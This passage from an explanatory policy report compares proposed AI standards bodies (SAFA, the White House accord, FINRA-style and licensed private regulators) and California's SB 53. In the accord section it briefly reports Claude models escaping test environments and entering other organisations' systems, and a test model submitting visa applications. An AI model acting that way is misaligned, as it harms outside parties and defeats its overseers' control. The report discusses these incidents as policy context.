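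Congress would therefore probably have to pair an AI standards body's power to ban models with a federal agency that could review each ban quickly, since a model might be obsolete in months. According to Kahn, the SEC is the only agency with explicit legal authority to delegate power to self-regulatory organisations. Its expertise is in brokers, so it would have to hire people who understood tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

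A purely voluntary AI body could expel a member without anyone's permission, as long as the expulsion didn't break antitrust law. But the expelled developer could keep selling its models, so the threat of expulsion would be weak.

Even with these powers, FINRA has many critics. It can label high-risk brokerage firms "restricted" to warn investors, but it labeled none in the first year after it gained this power. A consultancy that advises securities litigators counted at least 13 that deserved the label. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Firms in the three-firm example would also weigh the fine against the cost of complying.

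### What is known about SAFA

OpenAI has confirmed that it is working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. Nearly all other details about the body, including its name (the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA), functions and launch date, come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already talking before 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing.

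*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarizes the plan in detail. Besides setting standards for testing, incident reports and auditors, SAFA would specify how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made. That would address the problem Wang and colleagues found with the 2023 promises.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Some members thought CAISI had too few resources and wanted SAFA to run its own tests as well. CAISI had also been unstable. Its director resigned in July after about three months in the job.

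Membership was undecided too. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need testing, and the group didn't expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. People under discussion for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House, but the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

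Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had first wanted a public-private body. In July, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for one, which the SEC would supervise. The White House later drafted an executive order, which stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the idea. According to the unnamed sources, officials then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved.

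The loss of federal backing matters more than any other detail of the plan, because FINRA gets its power from that backing. SAFA might still get some leverage from customers and insurers, but no report describes an agreement with either. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would help much, and said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating one.

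SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026, but its founders were aiming for the end of the year or early 2027.

### The White House accord

A few days after the reports about SAFA, the White House announced a different arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

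*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the companies promised. The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The table combines the promises with the deadlines reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

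| Layer | What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
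| External auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the teams and auditors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The clause about hacking followed several embarrassing incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

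The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by adding outside auditors and, since December, deadlines. But the "minimum internal standards" are internal to each company, so Google and Meta could both comply while using different controls and tests, and the auditors' findings might not be comparable. Each company also hires its own auditor. The accord does call for the auditor to assess whether the controls work, which is a better question than the chemical industry's auditors asked.

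A company that ignored the accord would break no law, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Amodei signed but told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

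The task force may add some pressure. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. One of its leaders was to build a system for developers to report breaches, jailbreaks and other problems early. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the leaders warned companies that late reporting "will not be tolerated". But their first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

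The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which is the part of the accord closest to the work of a standards body. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's account of the December meeting, which mentions internal standards but no common ones.

### Would any of these bodies share the safety features?

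3GPP gives its members a complete technical specification to build from, while the AI bodies mostly plan to test, audit or advise developers who build their own safeguards.

| Body | Status in early December 2026 | What it shares or would share | What happens to a firm that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3GPP | Running since 1998 | Technical specifications for the whole system | Its products don't work on the networks |
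| Frontier Model Forum | Running since 2023 | Guidance, research funding and private warnings | No announced penalty |
| Hassabis's standards body | Proposal | Tests for frontier models | Nothing at first; later it couldn't deploy frontier models in the US |
| SAFA | Planned | Testing standards, incident-reporting rules and auditor qualifications | Undecided |
| White House accord | Signed, with first deadlines on 31 December | Possibly best practices | Criticism, and perhaps regulation later |

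If SAFA or Hassabis's body wrote common tests, it would spread evaluation suites, which are one of the three main kinds of safety feature. Neither plan includes a way to share Anthropic's weapons classifier with Google, or one company's interpretability tools with another. The Forum's warnings could help a member improve its own classifier, but the member would still have to do the work.

Some developers share safety software through other organisations. In February 2025, Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox helped launch ROOST, a non-profit that provides free safety tools for online platforms. OpenAI later worked with ROOST on gpt-oss-safeguard, its downloadable classifier. Such tools are voluntary and mostly help companies that can't afford to build their own.

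AI developers can adopt each other's technology when it has a network effect. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside software and data. OpenAI and Google announced support for it within about five months. Each gained from joining, because software written for a rival's model would then work with its own. A year after publishing the protocol, Anthropic handed it to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and Block. None of this required a threat from a regulator. The contrast with safety features fits the economic theory well, although connecting software is also much less sensitive than sharing a weapons filter.

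### Would the leaders write rules that suit themselves?

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel". He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but The Straits Times quotes him as saying the dispute is "over who writes them" and whose interests they protect.

FINRA's history gives this objection some support. Burton (2017), writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that FINRA's rules had played a key role in the decline of small brokerage firms. Other changes, such as falling commissions and electronic trading, also hurt small brokers, so the rules can't explain the whole decline. But rules with a high fixed cost usually hurt small firms more than large ones. Critics also accuse FINRA of being too lenient with its largest members. An AI body could have both faults, demanding expensive paperwork from every developer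 but rarely punishing a leading one.

Hassabis tried to answer the objection in advance. His plan would exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and give open-source developers seats on the board. This would protect most small companies, but one that was catching up would face the tests just as it became a serious competitor. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, was almost in that position in July 2026, with a model nearly as good as the best American ones.

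The body would also keep revising the threshold. If the three leading developers controlled the body, they could set the threshold to include a cheap rival or leave out some of their own models. Hassabis did not say how many seats the open-source developers would get. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members, which would be a sensible minimum for an AI body.

Hassabis wants developers to help fix critical weaknesses found after release. Developers of open-weight models can also complain that this rule would be harder for them to follow, because they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. They could reasonably ask for a different rule, but being unable to recall a flawed model also strengthens the case for testing it before release.

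The large companies are also divided. Zuckerberg and Huang, who run two of the largest, opposed the executive order that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted. This makes a single cartel of all the incumbents less plausible, but it doesn't address Gomez's worry about the few companies that would write the first rules.

### A federal agency, or licensed private regulators

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei would prefer to leave the final decision to the government, through a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a model's release from the first day. This would avoid the antitrust problem and solve the free-riding problem, because a developer couldn't gain by staying out. But the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected a licensing system, and the agency would have to compete with AI companies for the few people who can do the tests.

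In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that a government license several private regulators to achieve results it sets, such as a maximum rate of dangerous answers. Each developer would have to choose one of these regulators and pay for its services. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that let its clients miss the target.

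Regulators that compete for developers could keep up with the technology better than an agency that writes detailed rules, but developers might choose the most lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the companies selling bonds paid for the ratings. Competition would help only if the government could measure the results itself, and AI safety tests are not yet reliable enough to make that easy.

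SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have made certification by an approved private body voluntary. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. In the three-firm example, this protection would have to be worth more than 1.5 to each adopter. But if a weak certificate gave the same protection as a strong one, victims would lose a remedy and gain little safety in return.

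Fathom, a non-profit that supported the bill, is still campaigning for independent oversight. In October it announced a council of former governors, national security leaders and AI experts to promote the idea (Fathom, 2026).

### Separating the rules, the equipment and the tests

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a body like FINRA could work, but they would divide its job into three parts. People who receive no money from AI companies would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate benchmark. Independent institutions would then carry out the tests. Each developer would commit to providing both funding and access to its models, including unreleased ones, in a single multi-year agreement, so that it couldn't quietly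 withdraw either.

This plan has two advantages over SAFA. The companies that have to pass the test wouldn't write it, and a body that reached an unwelcome result would keep its access. OpenAI's loss of access to Anthropic's tools showed that the second advantage matters in practice. Funding independent test-writing would be harder. Nguyen and colleagues want neutral money but don't identify a source, and Hassabis expected most of the funding to come from industry.

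They also point out that, unlike FINRA, a body that examined every leading developer's unreleased models would be a prime target for foreign spies and would produce some findings that are themselves dangerous. They suggest deciding in advance which results will be public, which only the developer will see and which the government will classify.

They recommend certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result, because models change so fast. The chemical industry's experience makes this recommendation look weaker, but continuous monitoring could avoid the weakness of that industry's audits if it tracked how often a model gave dangerous answers.

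It is also unclear who outside the United States would accept an American body's verdict. Kahn thinks strict American standards could become the world's by default, just as many countries already rely on US drug approvals. Nguyen and colleagues expect European and Asian allies to be reluctant to trust a body funded by American companies, and propose reserving seats on it for allied governments.

### What California already requires

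California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The law defines these developers partly as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold spares small companies most of the cost, which answers part of the incumbency objection.

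California's law requires developers to explain how they take account of national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices, but it doesn't specify which classifier to use or what score to reach. The state can also seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer breaks its own framework. A voluntary standard could therefore carry a legal penalty without Congress passing anything. For example, if SAFA wrote a testing standard and OpenAI promised in its framework to follow it, California could probably treat skipping the tests as a violation.

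The penalty is small, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to owe it. A developer could also avoid it by leaving SAFA's standard out of its framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. One of those choices is how closely the state checks whether developers follow their frameworks.
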